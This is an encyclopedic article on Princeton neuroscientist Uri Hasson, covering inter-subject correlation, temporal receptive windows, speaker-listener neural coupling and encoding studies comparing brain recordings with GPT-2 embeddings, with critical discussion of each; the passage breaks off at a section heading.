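# Uri Hasson: Princeton neuroscientist of natural communication and language models

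## Training in Israel and New York, and the first film experiment

Uri Hasson is a neuroscientist and professor in Princeton University's Department of Psychology and Neuroscience Institute. He studies what people's brains do while they watch films, listen to stories and talk to one another, and more recently has compared human brains with the kind of neural network that underlies AI chatbots. He is best known for inter-subject correlation (ISC), a measure of how closely activity in one brain region follows the same course in different people watching or hearing the same thing. He and his colleagues introduced it in 2004 in a study of five volunteers who watched half an hour of a spaghetti western.

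His work uses two methods of recording brain activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly by tracking changes in blood oxygen over seconds. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes on the brain's surface to record activity with millisecond timing. Because the electrodes require surgery, researchers usually work with epilepsy patients who already have them for medical reasons. The early film experiments needed only fMRI. The later work also uses language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, usually the next word or word piece.

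Hasson grew up in Jerusalem, near an art cinema that showed four different films a day, according to *Clicking* (Hobson, 2018), a profile for Princeton's alumni magazine. He started in philosophy but grew dissatisfied with how it handled the mind ("it was always talking about possible worlds"). His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a first degree in philosophy and cognitive science (1991–1994) and a master's in cognitive science (1995–1998), both at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. From 1999 to 2004 he worked on a doctorate in neurobiology under Rafael Malach at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot. He then spent four years as a postdoctoral fellow with David Heeger and Nava Rubin at New York University, and moved to Princeton in 2008.

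### Faces in the centre, buildings at the edge

Malach's group was studying the layout of visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that handles sight. Researchers already knew that certain patches on the underside of the brain respond more to faces than to other objects, and that a neighbouring patch responds more to buildings. Some theorists thought the patches were specialised modules, while others thought every object evokes its own pattern across the whole area. Hasson, Levy and colleagues (2002) pointed out in *Eccentricity Bias as an Organizing Principle for Human High-Order Object Areas* that neither view explains why the building patch is consistently closer to the midline than the face patch across people.

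The group proposed that the layout follows eccentricity, the distance of an object from the centre of gaze. Early visual areas have an orderly map of eccentricity, with the centre of the visual field in one place and the edges in another. In 2001 the group reported that a cruder version of this map continues into the areas that respond to whole objects. Face patches responded more strongly to pictures at the centre of gaze, and building patches to pictures in the periphery. To check that this wasn't just because a picture of a face has more detail in its middle, the group also showed large faces and small buildings, and found the same pairing.

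The 2002 experiments tested the idea further with letters and words, which people read using central vision. If central vision is what matters, letters and words should activate the same side of the map as faces. Eleven right-handed volunteers looked at faces, buildings and unpronounceable strings of Hebrew characters, either in a small circle at the centre or in a ring far from it. The letter region lay in centre-biased cortex next to the face region, but mostly in the left hemisphere, whereas faces tend to activate the right more. Words gave the same result. Pictures of tools, which covered the same part of the visual field as the words, activated both central and peripheral areas, so the size of the words on the screen cannot fully explain the result.

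In a review from the same year, *The topography of high-order human object areas*, Malach, Levy and Hasson attributed this to "resolution needs". Recognising a face or a letter requires fine detail, which central vision supplies, while recognising a building requires combining features over a large area. This explanation is reasonable, but the scans show only that the two maps line up, not that the need for detail produced the alignment.

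### Five viewers and a western

These experiments used still pictures, which appeared for a fraction of a second while volunteers kept their eyes on a fixed point. Malach thought that films would come closer to how people normally see the world, since they move, have sound and stir emotion, as Weizmann USA's *Improving Health & Medicine* recounts. But the standard analysis starts from a prediction of when a brain region should become active, usually based on when the experimenter chose to show each picture, and nobody could make such a prediction for half an hour of film.

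Hasson, Nir and colleagues got round this in *Intersubject Synchronization of Cortical Activity During Natural Vision* (*Science*, March 2004) by using one person's brain activity to predict another's. Five people watched an uninterrupted 30 minutes of Sergio Leone's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (1966) in the scanner. They could look wherever they liked and only had to report the plot afterwards. The researchers aligned the five brains in a common coordinate system and smoothed the data to absorb small anatomical differences. Then, for each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue), they measured how well its activity over time in one viewer predicted the same voxel's activity in another.

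Across the ten possible pairs of the five viewers, an average of 29 per cent of the cortical surface showed a significant correlation, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The shared activity extended well beyond the areas for sight and hearing, into regions that earlier work had not linked to the senses. "To my surprise, people had very similar responses," Hasson told Hobson. Five people who lay in the dark with their eyes closed for ten minutes showed almost no correlation, which rules out the scanner and the data processing as the source of the viewers' correlations. Even during the film, activity in some areas consistently did not align between viewers. These included the prefrontal areas and the angular gyrus, a region towards the back of the parietal lobe.

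Part of the agreement between viewers came from a single wave of activity across much of the cortex. To find out what triggered it, the researchers worked backwards from the brain signal to the film, a method they called reverse correlation. They took the moments when the signal peaked, allowed three seconds for the lag of the blood response, and strung together the frames on screen at those moments. The frames showed largely gunshots, explosions and surprising plot turns, which suggests that the wave reflected arousal or attention. After the researchers subtracted it, activity in 24 per cent of the cortex still correlated between viewers.

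The group also applied the same procedure to single regions. In the face region, 15 of the 16 highest peaks coincided with faces, mostly close-ups, and in the building region 13 of 16 coincided with indoor or outdoor scenes. (The paper's captions give 16 and 12.) So the selectivity the group had mapped with flashed pictures held up when people moved their eyes freely over a crowded, moving image. The procedure also revealed a response nobody had looked for, in a patch of the postcentral sulcus near the cortex for touch, where 15 of 16 peaks coincided with delicate hand movements in the film.

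Reverse correlation is best used to generate hypotheses. People judged what the selected frames had in common, but when a frame showed a face, other things present, such as a hat, a horizon or music, could also have driven the response. Hasson and colleagues recommended the method for "pilot" searches, to be followed by controlled experiments. They took a step toward such experiments by showing nine people 15-second clips chosen to feature mainly faces, buildings, landscapes or other objects. The resulting map agreed well with the one from conventional still images.

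### What ISC measures

The exact definition is short. Take one region and record its activity at the same moments of the same film in several people. ISC is the Pearson correlation between one person's series and another's, or between one person's series and the average of everybody else's. With x for the first series, y for the second, and a bar for a mean over time:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

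Suppose that one viewer's signal at four moments is 1, 3, 2, 4 and that the average of the others is 2, 4, 1, 5. The viewer's mean is 2.5, so the departures from it are −1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. The others' mean is 3, with departures of −1, 1, −2 and 2. The products of the two departures at each moment are 1.5, 0.5, 1 and 3, which add up to 6. The squared departures add up to 5 for the viewer and 10 for the others, so the correlation is r = 6/√(5 × 10), or about 0.85. If another viewer's signal is 3, 3, 1, 1 and we keep the same average for simplicity, the products are −1, 1, 2 and −2, which add up to 0, so r = 0. Four moments are too few in practice. In *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*, a tutorial that Hasson co-wrote, Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues (2019) advise using at least 30 to 60 scans.

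The second viewer's region rose and fell nearly as much as the first viewer's, but at different times. ISC depends on this timing rather than on a region's overall activity, so adding 100 to every number in a series, or doubling them all, does not change r. A region whose activity drops at the same moments in everyone also has a high ISC.

*Reliability of cortical activity during natural stimulation* (2010), by Hasson, Malach and Heeger, describes an experiment from the New York years that supports this. Volunteers watched silent films forwards and backwards. Brain responses were the same size in both directions in all the areas the researchers examined, but in some higher areas the responses to the backward films were much less consistent. Eye movements were highly consistent in both directions, so they cannot explain the difference.

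ISC is also easy to confuse with functional connectivity, the correlation between two different regions in the same brain. Breathing and head movements disturb the signal from many parts of a brain at once, and can make two regions look connected when they are not. Two people scanned separately do not normally breathe or move in sync, so comparing their brains removes most of this noise. Nastase and colleagues also describe a hybrid method, which correlates one region in one person with a different region in another to find networks that the film or story synchronizes.

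In the tutorial's example, where half of each person's signal is common to everyone, comparing pairs gives an r of about 0.5, while comparing each person with the average of the rest gives about 0.71 because averaging removes noise. This difference may explain a discrepancy in the literature on the western. *Neurocinematics* (Hasson, Landesman and colleagues, 2008) gives the correlated share of cortex as about 45 per cent and attributes that figure to the original five viewers. The 2010 review repeats the figure, but its map comes from a new run of the experiment with eight viewers, in two groups whose averages the researchers correlated. Any such percentage depends on the threshold and the method. The ten pairs in the 2004 study are also not independent observations, since each viewer appears in four of them. The tutorial warns against ordinary t-tests on such pairs and recommends resampling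 methods.

### From one film to several

At New York University, Hasson asked whether any moving picture would do. With Heeger, Rubin and others he filmed a Sunday morning concert in Washington Square Park, in a single ten-minute shot from a fixed camera, and showed it to people in the scanner. Less than 5 per cent of the cortex responded alike, mostly early visual and auditory areas. The figures that Hobson reports for other material are 18 per cent for an episode of the comedy *Curb Your Enthusiasm* and more than 65 per cent for one of *Alfred Hitchcock Presents*. (Shuffling the shots of silent films also led the group to temporal receptive windows, the span of past input that affects a region's present response.)

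Hasson and colleagues described the differences between films as degrees of "control" over viewers' brains, by which they meant only that the sequence of responses was reliable and predictable. They then treated control of brain states as control of percepts, emotions and thoughts, on the assumption that mental states are tightly related to brain states. That inference is loose, because two viewers could show the same rise and fall in a region and still think different things. Comparing one park video with one Leone film is also weak evidence for a conclusion about editing, since the two also differ in plot, music and how much they give viewers to care about. Hasson and colleagues acknowledged that an unedited basketball game might control viewers' responses more than the park video did.

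### What a shared response leaves open

The tutorial by Nastase and colleagues splits a person's signal into three parts:

x(t) = α·c(t) + β·id(t) + ε(t)

Here c is the response to the film that all viewers share, id is the response specific to one viewer, and ε is everything else, including scanner noise and unrelated thoughts. Only c correlates between people, so ISC rises with α and does not capture id or ε. If the film reminds a viewer of her own childhood, her response may be strong and meaningful, but it will look the same as noise.

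The usual remedy is to show the film again. If the viewer with the signal 3, 3, 1, 1 produces it a second time, her two viewings have a correlation of 1, and the response was real. Hasson, Avidan and colleagues did this with the Leone film in *Shared and Idiosyncratic Cortical Activation Patterns in Autism* (2009). Autistic adults correlated with one another much less than other adults did. But individual autistic viewers also showed responses that recurred from one viewing to the next, so at least part of the difference between them was stable and personal, rather than the result of weak or noisy responses. People habituate to a repeated film, however, and the method still misses a personal response that comes at a different moment each time.

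A second approach, which Finn et al. (2020) call "idiosynchrony", treats the disagreement as data and tests whether people who are alike in some trait also have similar brain responses. Leipold, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-subject correlations and their behavioral associations vary across movies*, analysed 318 people and 36 films. The broad map of shared responses looked much as it had in earlier studies, which supports the 2004 result, but the links to behaviour were not consistent across films. In the main dataset, 112 people watched eight animated shorts, and the researchers looked for regions where people who judged a set of unfamiliar objects alike also had similar responses. The maps of these links had an average correlation of 0.01 from one film to the next. The approach did find a link in three regions when the researchers pooled all eight films. Still, a finding about personality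 or diagnosis that rests on one film deserves little confidence until someone repeats it with another.

ISC also doesn't show which feature of a film a region responds to. A gunshot is loud, sudden and frightening, and it may change the plot. ISC will be high if a region responds to any of these features in every viewer. It could even reflect breathing more than brain activity, since a tense scene can make a whole audience hold its breath, and breathing alters the fMRI signal. However, the 2010 review describes recordings from 53 single neurons in the auditory cortex of two epilepsy patients who watched the Leone film. The fMRI signal predicted from those neurons' firing correlated at 0.75 with scans of eleven healthy viewers, which is strong evidence of a neural source, though only for auditory cortex.

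Hasson, Malach and Heeger conceded that with stimuli this complex, it is difficult to tell what drives a reliable response. One approach is to change the stimulus. At New York University, the group compared Charlie Chaplin's *City Lights* without its soundtrack with an audiobook of *Alice in Wonderland*. Activity in visual cortex correlated between participants only for the film, and activity in auditory cortex only for the book. A few regions, including the superior temporal sulcus, correlated for both, so they may track events or people regardless of the medium. Another approach, which *Beyond the canonical HRF* (2026) describes as increasingly common, is to measure features of the film or story directly and test which of them predict brain activity. For spoken stories, this requires a numerical description of what the words mean in context. According to the Hasson Lab's *People* page,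 deep learning supplied the explicit models that ISC lacked.

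## Princeton and the study of communication between people

Hasson joined Princeton as an assistant professor in 2008. He became an associate professor in 2014 and a full professor in 2017. In 2016 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave him a Director's Pioneer Award to fund his project "A Novel Neural Approach for Assessing Communication". His other NIH grants since 2010 have funded research on how the brain combines information over long periods and on what happens between the brains of people talking to each other.

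### Shuffled films and stories

The first film experiments showed which brain regions respond alike in different viewers, but not how much of the film a region needs to do so. A single frame is enough to detect brightness but not to understand a joke, which depends on what came before it. In *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*, Lerner, Honey and colleagues (2011) call the stretch of past input that affects a region its temporal receptive window. They compare it to a visual neuron's receptive field, the part of the scene to which the neuron responds. Receptive fields grow larger from early visual areas to later ones, and Hasson's group expected temporal windows to lengthen in a similar way.

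To find the windows, the researchers cut a film or story into pieces, shuffle them and play the same shuffled version to everybody. Then they calculate ISC for each region. A region that responds only to the present moment should respond similarly in everyone, however short the pieces are. If a region needs half a minute of coherent input, its responses should be similar across people only when the pieces are at least that long.

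Hasson, Yang and colleagues (2008) first did this with silent films, in *A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex*. They used Charlie Chaplin films, cut into pieces of 4, 12 and 36 seconds, according to Princeton University's *Hasson brings real life into the lab to examine cognitive processing* (2011). Early visual areas responded just as reliably when the pieces were shuffled. In *The Arrow of Time*, a commentary on the study, Carvalho and Kriegeskorte (2008) report that the superior temporal sulcus and the precuneus needed pieces of about 12 seconds, and that the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, needed about 36. Some reviewers hated the loss of experimental control. In *Uncovering a Timescale Hierarchy by Studying the Brain in a Natural Context* (2025), Hasson recalls more than ten rounds of revisions and worrying that his career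 had hit a dead end.

At Princeton, Lerner and colleagues repeated the experiment with a seven-minute comic story that Jim O'Grady told live in New York. They played it intact, backwards, and with its 608 words, 69 sentences or 11 paragraphs in random order, and analysed the responses of 11 listeners to each version. The table shows the most disrupted version that still drew similar responses from listeners.

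| Most disrupted version with a shared response | Average length of a piece | Region |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards | – | Early auditory cortex |
| Shuffled words | 0.7 seconds | Next to it, on the superior temporal gyrus |
| Shuffled sentences | 7.7 seconds | Further back on the same gyrus |
| Shuffled paragraphs | 38.1 seconds | TPJ, precuneus |
| Intact story only | 7 minutes | Medial prefrontal cortex |

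As with the films played backwards, the signal varied just as much in regions where listeners no longer agreed. The researchers also put the recorded brain responses back into the story's original order and compared them with responses to the intact story. In the sentence region, the response to a sentence was much the same whether it came in its proper place or at random. In the TPJ, that was true only of whole paragraphs. (They had to leave out sentences shorter than six seconds, 46 per cent of the total, because the blood response blurs anything that brief.)

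The method gives only a rough range for each window. A region that responds reliably to shuffled sentences but not to shuffled words needs more than about one second of context and no more than about eight. Lerner and colleagues conclude that high-level areas can accumulate information over "many minutes", but that is hard to support with a seven-minute story whose longest shuffled pieces averaged 38 seconds.

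It is also unclear why listeners' responses should become less alike. They all hear the same shuffled words, so a region that added up the last 30 seconds of input could still respond the same way in each of them. Carvalho and Kriegeskorte suggest that a high-level region may disengage when its input makes no sense and continue with activity unrelated to it. If so, the experiments measure how much coherent input a region needs before it follows the story, which is related to how far back its memory goes but not the same.

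### Memory as part of processing

If a remark from half a minute ago changes how a brain region responds now, some trace of it must have lasted. Hasson and Christopher Honey, then a postdoctoral researcher in the lab, spent weeks trying to decide whether to call this short-term, working or long-term memory, but none of the labels fitted well. Models of working memory usually use separate circuits to process incoming information and to hold it until it is needed. In an interview with Azvolinsky (2016), in *Three Views on Psychology*, Hasson traced this division to computer science, since modern computers process information in one part and store it in another.

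In *Hierarchical process memory* (2015), Hasson, Chen and Honey dropped the division between processing and memory. They argued that virtually all cortical circuits can accumulate information over time, for tens to hundreds of milliseconds in early sensory areas and for much longer in higher ones. A language area would then relate the end of a sentence to its beginning without retrieving the beginning from a separate store. Hasson points out that a single neuron both processes and stores information, because it combines its inputs and can change its connections with other neurons.

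The shuffling experiments are consistent with this view but don't establish it, because they show that earlier input affects a region's response, and a separate store could have supplied that input. Other recordings that Hasson cites support it better. ECoG recordings made during a film, which avoid the delay of the blood response, showed a similar ordering of regions, and recordings from single neurons in monkeys also showed a hierarchy of timescales. Both make it more plausible that slow accumulation is a property of the local circuit.

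The theory still includes some storage. In it, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, supplies high-level areas with information from minutes, days or even years ago. Carvalho and Kriegeskorte had raised a related problem in 2008. When people picture a face they haven't seen for years, visual regions are thought to host the image, which raises the question of whether those regions have a window of years. If every influence of the past counts, the term becomes much less useful.

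Older models of working memory may also still hold for the tasks that inspired them. Lerner and colleagues accept that these models can account for controlled experiments, such as remembering a list of unrelated items, but they object that the models predict little about how people build up the meaning of a story.

### One speaker and eleven listeners

The experiments so far had scanned only the audience. For *Speaker–listener neural coupling underlies successful communication* (2010), Stephens, Silbert and Hasson scanned the storyteller too. According to Princeton University, the speaker was Lauren Silbert herself, a graduate student in the lab. She told an unrehearsed 15-minute story about a disastrous high-school prom, with two suitors, a fistfight and a car accident. A microphone cancelled the scanner's noise, and she had practised keeping her head still. Eleven people then listened to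 the recording in the scanner and afterwards wrote down as much of the story as they could remember.

For each small region of the brain, the researchers predicted a listener's activity from the speaker's activity in the same place. They did not know in advance how far apart in time the two would be, so they used nine copies of the speaker's signal, shifted in steps of 1.5 seconds from six seconds earlier to six seconds later:

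listener(t) = Σ βₖ · speaker(t + 1.5k), with k running from −4 to 4

Regression finds the weights β that make the prediction as accurate as possible. A large weight at k = −2 means the listener's activity now resembles the speaker's three seconds ago. A large weight at k = 2 means it resembles the speaker's activity three seconds from now, so the listener is ahead.

The prediction worked in early auditory cortex, in the classic language areas, and in regions outside them such as the precuneus and medial prefrontal cortex. On average, the listeners' brain activity lagged the speaker's by one to three seconds, but listeners showed no lag relative to one another. The speaker's activity was clearly ahead in the precuneus and the right temporoparietal junction. In the striatum (a structure deep in the brain) and parts of the prefrontal cortex, the listeners' activity came first, which Stephens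 and colleagues took as a sign that the listeners were predicting what she would say.

Six raters scored the written accounts for comprehension. Listeners whose brains were coupled to the speaker's over a larger area tended to score higher (r = 0.55), but the p-value, just under 0.07, missed the usual threshold of 0.05. The relation was stronger for the area in which listeners' brain activity preceded the speaker's (r = 0.75, p < 0.01). Without one outlying listener, the two correlations rose to 0.76 and 0.93.

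These last figures are weak evidence. With 11 people, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.93, and the researchers had examined several kinds of timing before choosing this one. Even if the relation is real, prediction may help people understand a story, understanding may make the story easier to predict, or attention may produce both.

### What "coupling" means

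Activity in two brains can correlate only because both are responding to the same sound. This could have happened here, since the speaker could hear her own voice. Stephens and colleagues addressed this concern in three ways.

One is timing. If the speaker were just another listener to her own story, her brain activity should have lined up in time with the listeners' activity, as theirs did with one another's. It did in early auditory cortex, where the shared sound is enough to explain the match. But shared sound cannot easily explain the regions where her activity was seconds ahead of theirs.

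The researchers also scanned a Russian speaker telling a story and played it to 11 people who knew no Russian. This time the listeners' brain activity did not significantly match the speaker's, or one another's. When the researchers loosened the statistical threshold a great deal, some similarity among listeners appeared, but only in early auditory cortex, so the sound of speech alone does not produce the widespread coupling. Silbert also told a second story in the scanner, and her brain activity while telling it did not predict the activity of people listening to the first story. The coupling therefore does not arise simply because speaker and listener are both processing language.

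The controls don't show which part of understanding a story produced the resemblance. People who don't understand a story can't follow its plot, picture the fistfight or feel sorry for the teller, so the Russian test removed all of these at once. Some of the resemblance may come from Silbert and her listeners reacting separately to the same events, with Silbert a little ahead because she knew what was coming. Her words did, in one sense, cause the listeners' responses, but the correlation doesn't show that the process that produced a sentence in her brain was repeated in theirs.

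The listeners heard a recording, so they could not affect the speaker. Back-and-forth conversation therefore cannot explain why their prefrontal activity preceded hers. Prediction is a reasonable explanation, but her prefrontal response to an event may have come late, perhaps after she had finished describing it.

Hasson told Princeton University that "maybe the brain has one system, not two" for producing and understanding language. The 2010 paper is more cautious and acknowledges that fMRI cannot show whether speaking and listening use the same neurons or two separate populations that lie side by side. The Hasson Lab now describes successful communication as "literally written in synchronized neural activity". This is stronger than the evidence, and "synchronized" is an odd word for a result whose main feature was a delay.

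Later studies add support to the basic finding, which had rested on one speaker. *Measuring speaker–listener neural coupling with functional near infrared spectroscopy* (Liu, Piazza and colleagues, 2017), which Hasson co-wrote, used a different technique and again found that listeners lagged behind the speaker but not behind one another. Both effects vanished when listeners didn't know the language. *Content-specific coordination of listeners' to speakers' EEG during communication* (Kuhlen, Allefeld and Haynes, 2012), from a laboratory in Berlin, dealt more neatly with the shared sound. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 12 speakers and 12 listeners. The listeners watched superimposed videos of two speakers telling different stories at once, so the sound and picture were the same whichever story they followed. The researchers reported that coordination between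 speakers and listeners depended on the content.

In another test, reported in *Shared memories reveal shared structure in neural activity across individuals* (2017), Chen, Leong, Hasson and colleagues had people watch a film and then recall it aloud. Hasson cites the study as evidence that brain responses can align across people during recall. The common source is the film they had watched, not a shared soundtrack during recall, because each person chose different words and spoke at a different speed. The finding supports the idea that people represent the same events in similar ways, but it doesn't show one person's brain activity shaping another's.

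Correlating a speaker's brain activity with a listener's also can't identify what the two have in common. Di Liberto and Ip (2025), in *Speech Neurophysiology in Realistic Contexts*, consider such comparisons good at finding similarities between people but less suited to separating the properties of language. A conversation study, *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain*, used a language model for that purpose.

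### The dispute over natural stimuli

In *Keep it real* (2020), Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson questioned the priority their field gives to experimental control, and Hasson returned to the subject in his 2025 account. He starts with the experiments of his student days, in which participants kept their gaze fixed and viewed flashed pictures. Each restriction removed something that might confuse the result, and researchers hoped that many such studies would eventually add up to a model of the brain.

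Hasson doubts that results from studying each feature separately will add up to an account of how the brain responds to all of them together. Outside the laboratory, colour, movement, sound and memory vary together and affect one another, so the response to one in isolation may not predict the response to the whole. This is possible, but his own results are mixed. The brain regions that prefer faces and buildings kept those preferences when people watched the western, so in that case responses to flashed pictures had predicted responses to the film well.

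He then argues that context is part of what the brain processes, and that standard methods average it away. "Cold" has different meanings in remarks about the weather and about someone's character. An experimenter who averages the response to every "cold" loses that difference, just as averaging every close-up in the western would blur Clint Eastwood with Eli Wallach. This seems right, and it is the strongest part of the case, because no experiment with isolated half-second pictures could have found a region whose response depends on 30 seconds of story.

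Hasson concludes from this that repeating an experiment exactly shows only that the effect exists under those conditions. If it disappears whenever the conditions become more lifelike, he thinks researchers should question its relevance to everyday thought. But an effect can still matter even if other things in a film mask it. Physicists use vacuum chambers to remove this kind of interference.

The usual objection to natural stimuli is that too many things change together. Mecklenbrauck and Schubotz (2026) show in *Time points or plot points* that the shuffling experiments have this problem. A longer piece of film also contains more camera angles and more plot, so a region that responds reliably only to long pieces might depend on either the duration or the content.

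To separate the two, they took still frames from *Forrest Gump*, from either single shots or whole scenes, and showed them to 48 people at three frames per second. Each run of frames lasted 4, 12 or 36 seconds, whether it came from a shot or a scene. Scenes produced more agreement between viewers than shots did in brain areas that handle the visual layout of a place, and 12-second runs produced more than 4-second runs in neighbouring areas more closely tied to memory. Averaged over shots and scenes, no region showed more agreement at 36 seconds than at 12, which is hard to explain by duration alone. However, the slideshow was a poor substitute for a film because it was too slow to give an impression of movement and squeezed scenes into fewer frames than they would normally fill.

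Mecklenbrauck and Schubotz could separate time from content only by giving up much of what made the film natural. Hasson's group had done something similar by having people listen to 608 words in random order, which does not happen outside a laboratory. The discovery of temporal receptive windows came from a controlled change to natural material, so it does not clearly favor either natural or controlled experiments. In 2011 Hasson said he started with the mess of real life and gradually simplified it, while most researchers worked in the opposite direction. "The hope is that we meet at the middle," he told Princeton University. By 2025 he was writing that controlled experiments cannot accurately capture how the brain processes real experience.

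Di Liberto and Ip take a position closer to Hasson's earlier one. Experiments with isolated syllables or words are designed to exclude grammar and wider meaning, but they may also make the brain work in unusual ways. Recorded stories are more lifelike, but they differ in so many respects that Di Liberto and Ip warn against drawing conclusions from any one study. They see regression as a partial solution because it can estimate the separate contributions of sounds and words to a single brain recording of someone listening to ordinary speech.

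## Comparing brains with language models, and the work with Google Research

With language models, Hasson's group could represent words in context as numbers, which a regression can relate to brain activity. Traditional theories of language combine symbols such as nouns and verbs according to rules, and they are poorly suited to words like "cold", whose meaning shifts with context. A language model learns from ordinary text, and its numbers for each word depend on the words before it. This approach suited Hasson's laboratory, which already worked with whole stories. In 2022 Hasson turned his long-running course on social neuroscience into one on deep learning as a cognitive model.

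Hasson was a Google Research fellow from 2018 to 2021, and he did much of this work with the company. The central paper is *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022). Its Google co-authors include software engineer Mariano Schain, Avinatan Hassidim and Yossi Matias, who also worked on two of the group's 2025 studies.

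Three of Hasson's trainees have been central to the research. Ariel Goldstein, a postdoctoral fellow in the lab from 2017 to 2022, led the 2022 paper and several follow-up papers. He is now an assistant professor at the Hebrew University, and *Deciphering language processing in the human brain through LLM representations* (Schain and Goldstein, 2025) also lists him as a visiting researcher at Google. Samuel Nastase joined as a postdoctoral fellow in 2017 and worked on methods, including the ISC tutorial. He was the senior author of *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (Kumar, Sumers and colleagues, 2024). He is now at the University of Southern California. Zaid Zada, who began his doctorate with Hasson in 2018 and is still at Princeton, led the lab's study of pairs in conversation.

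### From a word to a brain signal

The 2022 study used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 receives text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and passes them through 48 layers of calculation. Each layer produces a new list of numbers for every token, called a contextual embedding because it also draws on the tokens before it. The numbers for "shot" therefore differ depending on whether someone takes a shot with a camera or drinks one at a bar. Older methods such as GloVe produce static embeddings, which are the same in both cases.

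For each word, the group took GPT-2's last-layer embedding from the token before it. For "monkeys" in "to try to entice the monkeys", they used the numbers GPT-2 computed at "the", because GPT-2 predicts the next word from those numbers. The embedding therefore describes the preceding context and the words likely to follow, but GPT-2 computes it before receiving "monkeys".

An encoding model links these numbers to the brain. The researchers reduced each embedding to 50 numbers and lined up the words with the ECoG recording. For one electrode, at one delay from the start of each word, they fitted a regression:

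predicted signal = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₅₀x₅₀

Here x₁ to x₅₀ are the word's 50 numbers, and the weights β are the same for every word. The researchers found the weights using 90 per cent of the words, predicted the signal for the other 10 per cent, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every word. The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded signals. They did this for each electrode at 161 delays, from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after.

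"Predict" can mislead here, because the researchers had the complete recording and transcript and could use a word to estimate brain activity from before the patient heard it. A good score at a negative delay means that the word and the earlier activity are statistically related. Showing that the brain was anticipating the word requires a further argument.

### The podcast experiment

Nine epilepsy patients listened to a 30-minute story from *This American Life* while 1,339 electrodes recorded their brain activity. Goldstein and colleagues used the recordings to argue that brains and language models share certain principles, including predicting the next word.

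They first checked how well people can predict words. They divided the story among six groups of 50 online volunteers, who saw up to ten words at a time and typed the next one. On average, 28 per cent of the volunteers got each word right, while always answering "the" would have been right 6 per cent of the time. The words people found easy to predict were mostly those to which GPT-2 gave a high probability (r = 0.79), though the correlation fell to 0.46 when GPT-2 had only two words of context. The most common human answer matched GPT-2's top choice for 49.1 per cent of words. These results are good evidence that people can predict words in a story when asked to, but they don't show that people do so while simply listening.

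The patients were not told to predict anything. Using static GloVe embeddings, the researchers found 160 electrodes in the left hemisphere where the encoding model worked. Scores were highest 150 to 200 milliseconds after a word began, but were already above chance 800 milliseconds before it. Smoothing the recordings could have made activity appear at most 93 milliseconds too early, not enough to explain the result. Goldstein and colleagues interpreted the early scores as direct evidence that the brain continuously predicts upcoming words.

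There is another explanation, which they knew about. Neighbouring words are correlated. If "Holmes" usually follows "Sherlock", a regression can use "Holmes" to estimate the brain's response to "Sherlock", and it will look as if the brain had anticipated "Holmes". Goldstein and colleagues tried to rule this out in several ways:

- They removed the information in each GloVe embedding that it shared with the previous word's.
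- They gave each word a random list of numbers, so that related words no longer had similar embeddings, and removed word pairs that occurred more than once.
- They compared a model that had only the previous word with one that also had the upcoming word. The second did better before the upcoming word began.
- They examined words that GPT-2 had failed to predict. Before such a word, brain activity fitted the word GPT-2 had wrongly predicted. Afterwards it fitted the word the patient actually heard.

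The effect survived all of these tests, and the last seemed especially convincing.

### Whether the brain made the prediction

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, repeated the analysis on the sound of the recording, which cannot predict words. They measured the speech's overall loudness and its energy in eight frequency bands, then used each word's embedding to estimate the sound before the word began. The estimates were better than chance, and even better for predictable words. Researchers had treated the same pattern in brain recordings as a sign of prediction. The pattern appeared in the sound of both ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories and the podcast from the 2022 study.

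The regression could still estimate the preceding sound under the earlier controls, which used random embeddings and removed repeated word pairs. Schönmann and colleagues also subtracted from each embedding everything that a linear regression could predict from the previous word's embedding. After that, one embedding no longer predicted another, but embeddings still predicted the sound. As long as an embedding identifies its word, a regression can learn what tends to come before that word. Cleaning the embeddings leaves these regularities in the story that the listener's brain is responding to.

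Another dataset, which used computer-generated speech, supports the same conclusion. Predictable words had no clear advantage in either the sound or the listeners' brain recordings. But each listener provided much less data, which could have hidden a small effect.

The test with GPT-2's wrong predictions has the same weakness, because GPT-2 computes each prediction from the preceding words. If the story says "Sherlock smiled" but GPT-2 predicted "Holmes" after "Sherlock", then "Holmes" is a better clue than "smiled" to the word the patient has just heard. "Holmes" should therefore fit the brain activity before "smiled" better, whether or not the patient expected it.

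In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024) used the podcast recordings and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They found the early effect in both, even after removing the influence of the previous eight words from each embedding. They concluded that correlations between neighbouring words could not explain the effect, but the results with sound show that this kind of correction is not enough.

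Azizpour and colleagues then ran a more informative test. If the brain activates a word's representation early, a model fitted to activity about 300 milliseconds after the word begins should also work on activity before the word. It worked only in a narrow window just before the word, accounting for at most 400 milliseconds of the early effect. Even this overlap disappeared when the researchers removed the correlation between earlier and later brain activity. Adding the next word's embedding to the model helped only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began, when listeners were usually already hearing the next word. These results count against the simplest version of Hasson's claim, but the brain could still represent an expected word in a different form from a heard one. Azizpour and colleagues note that the response to a heard word itself changes quickly.

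Schönmann and colleagues do not deny that people predict language, since there is other evidence for it, such as faster reading of predictable words. They suggest using the sound as a benchmark. If a word is more strongly related to earlier brain activity than to earlier sound, the brain may be adding information beyond what is in the sound. Their MEG data did not pass this test, but ECoG data are less noisy and might. In a 2026 commentary, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello called for experiments that test cause and effect. Until one of these succeeds, the 2022 recordings are weak evidence that the brain predicts words before they are heard.

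### Surprise and context

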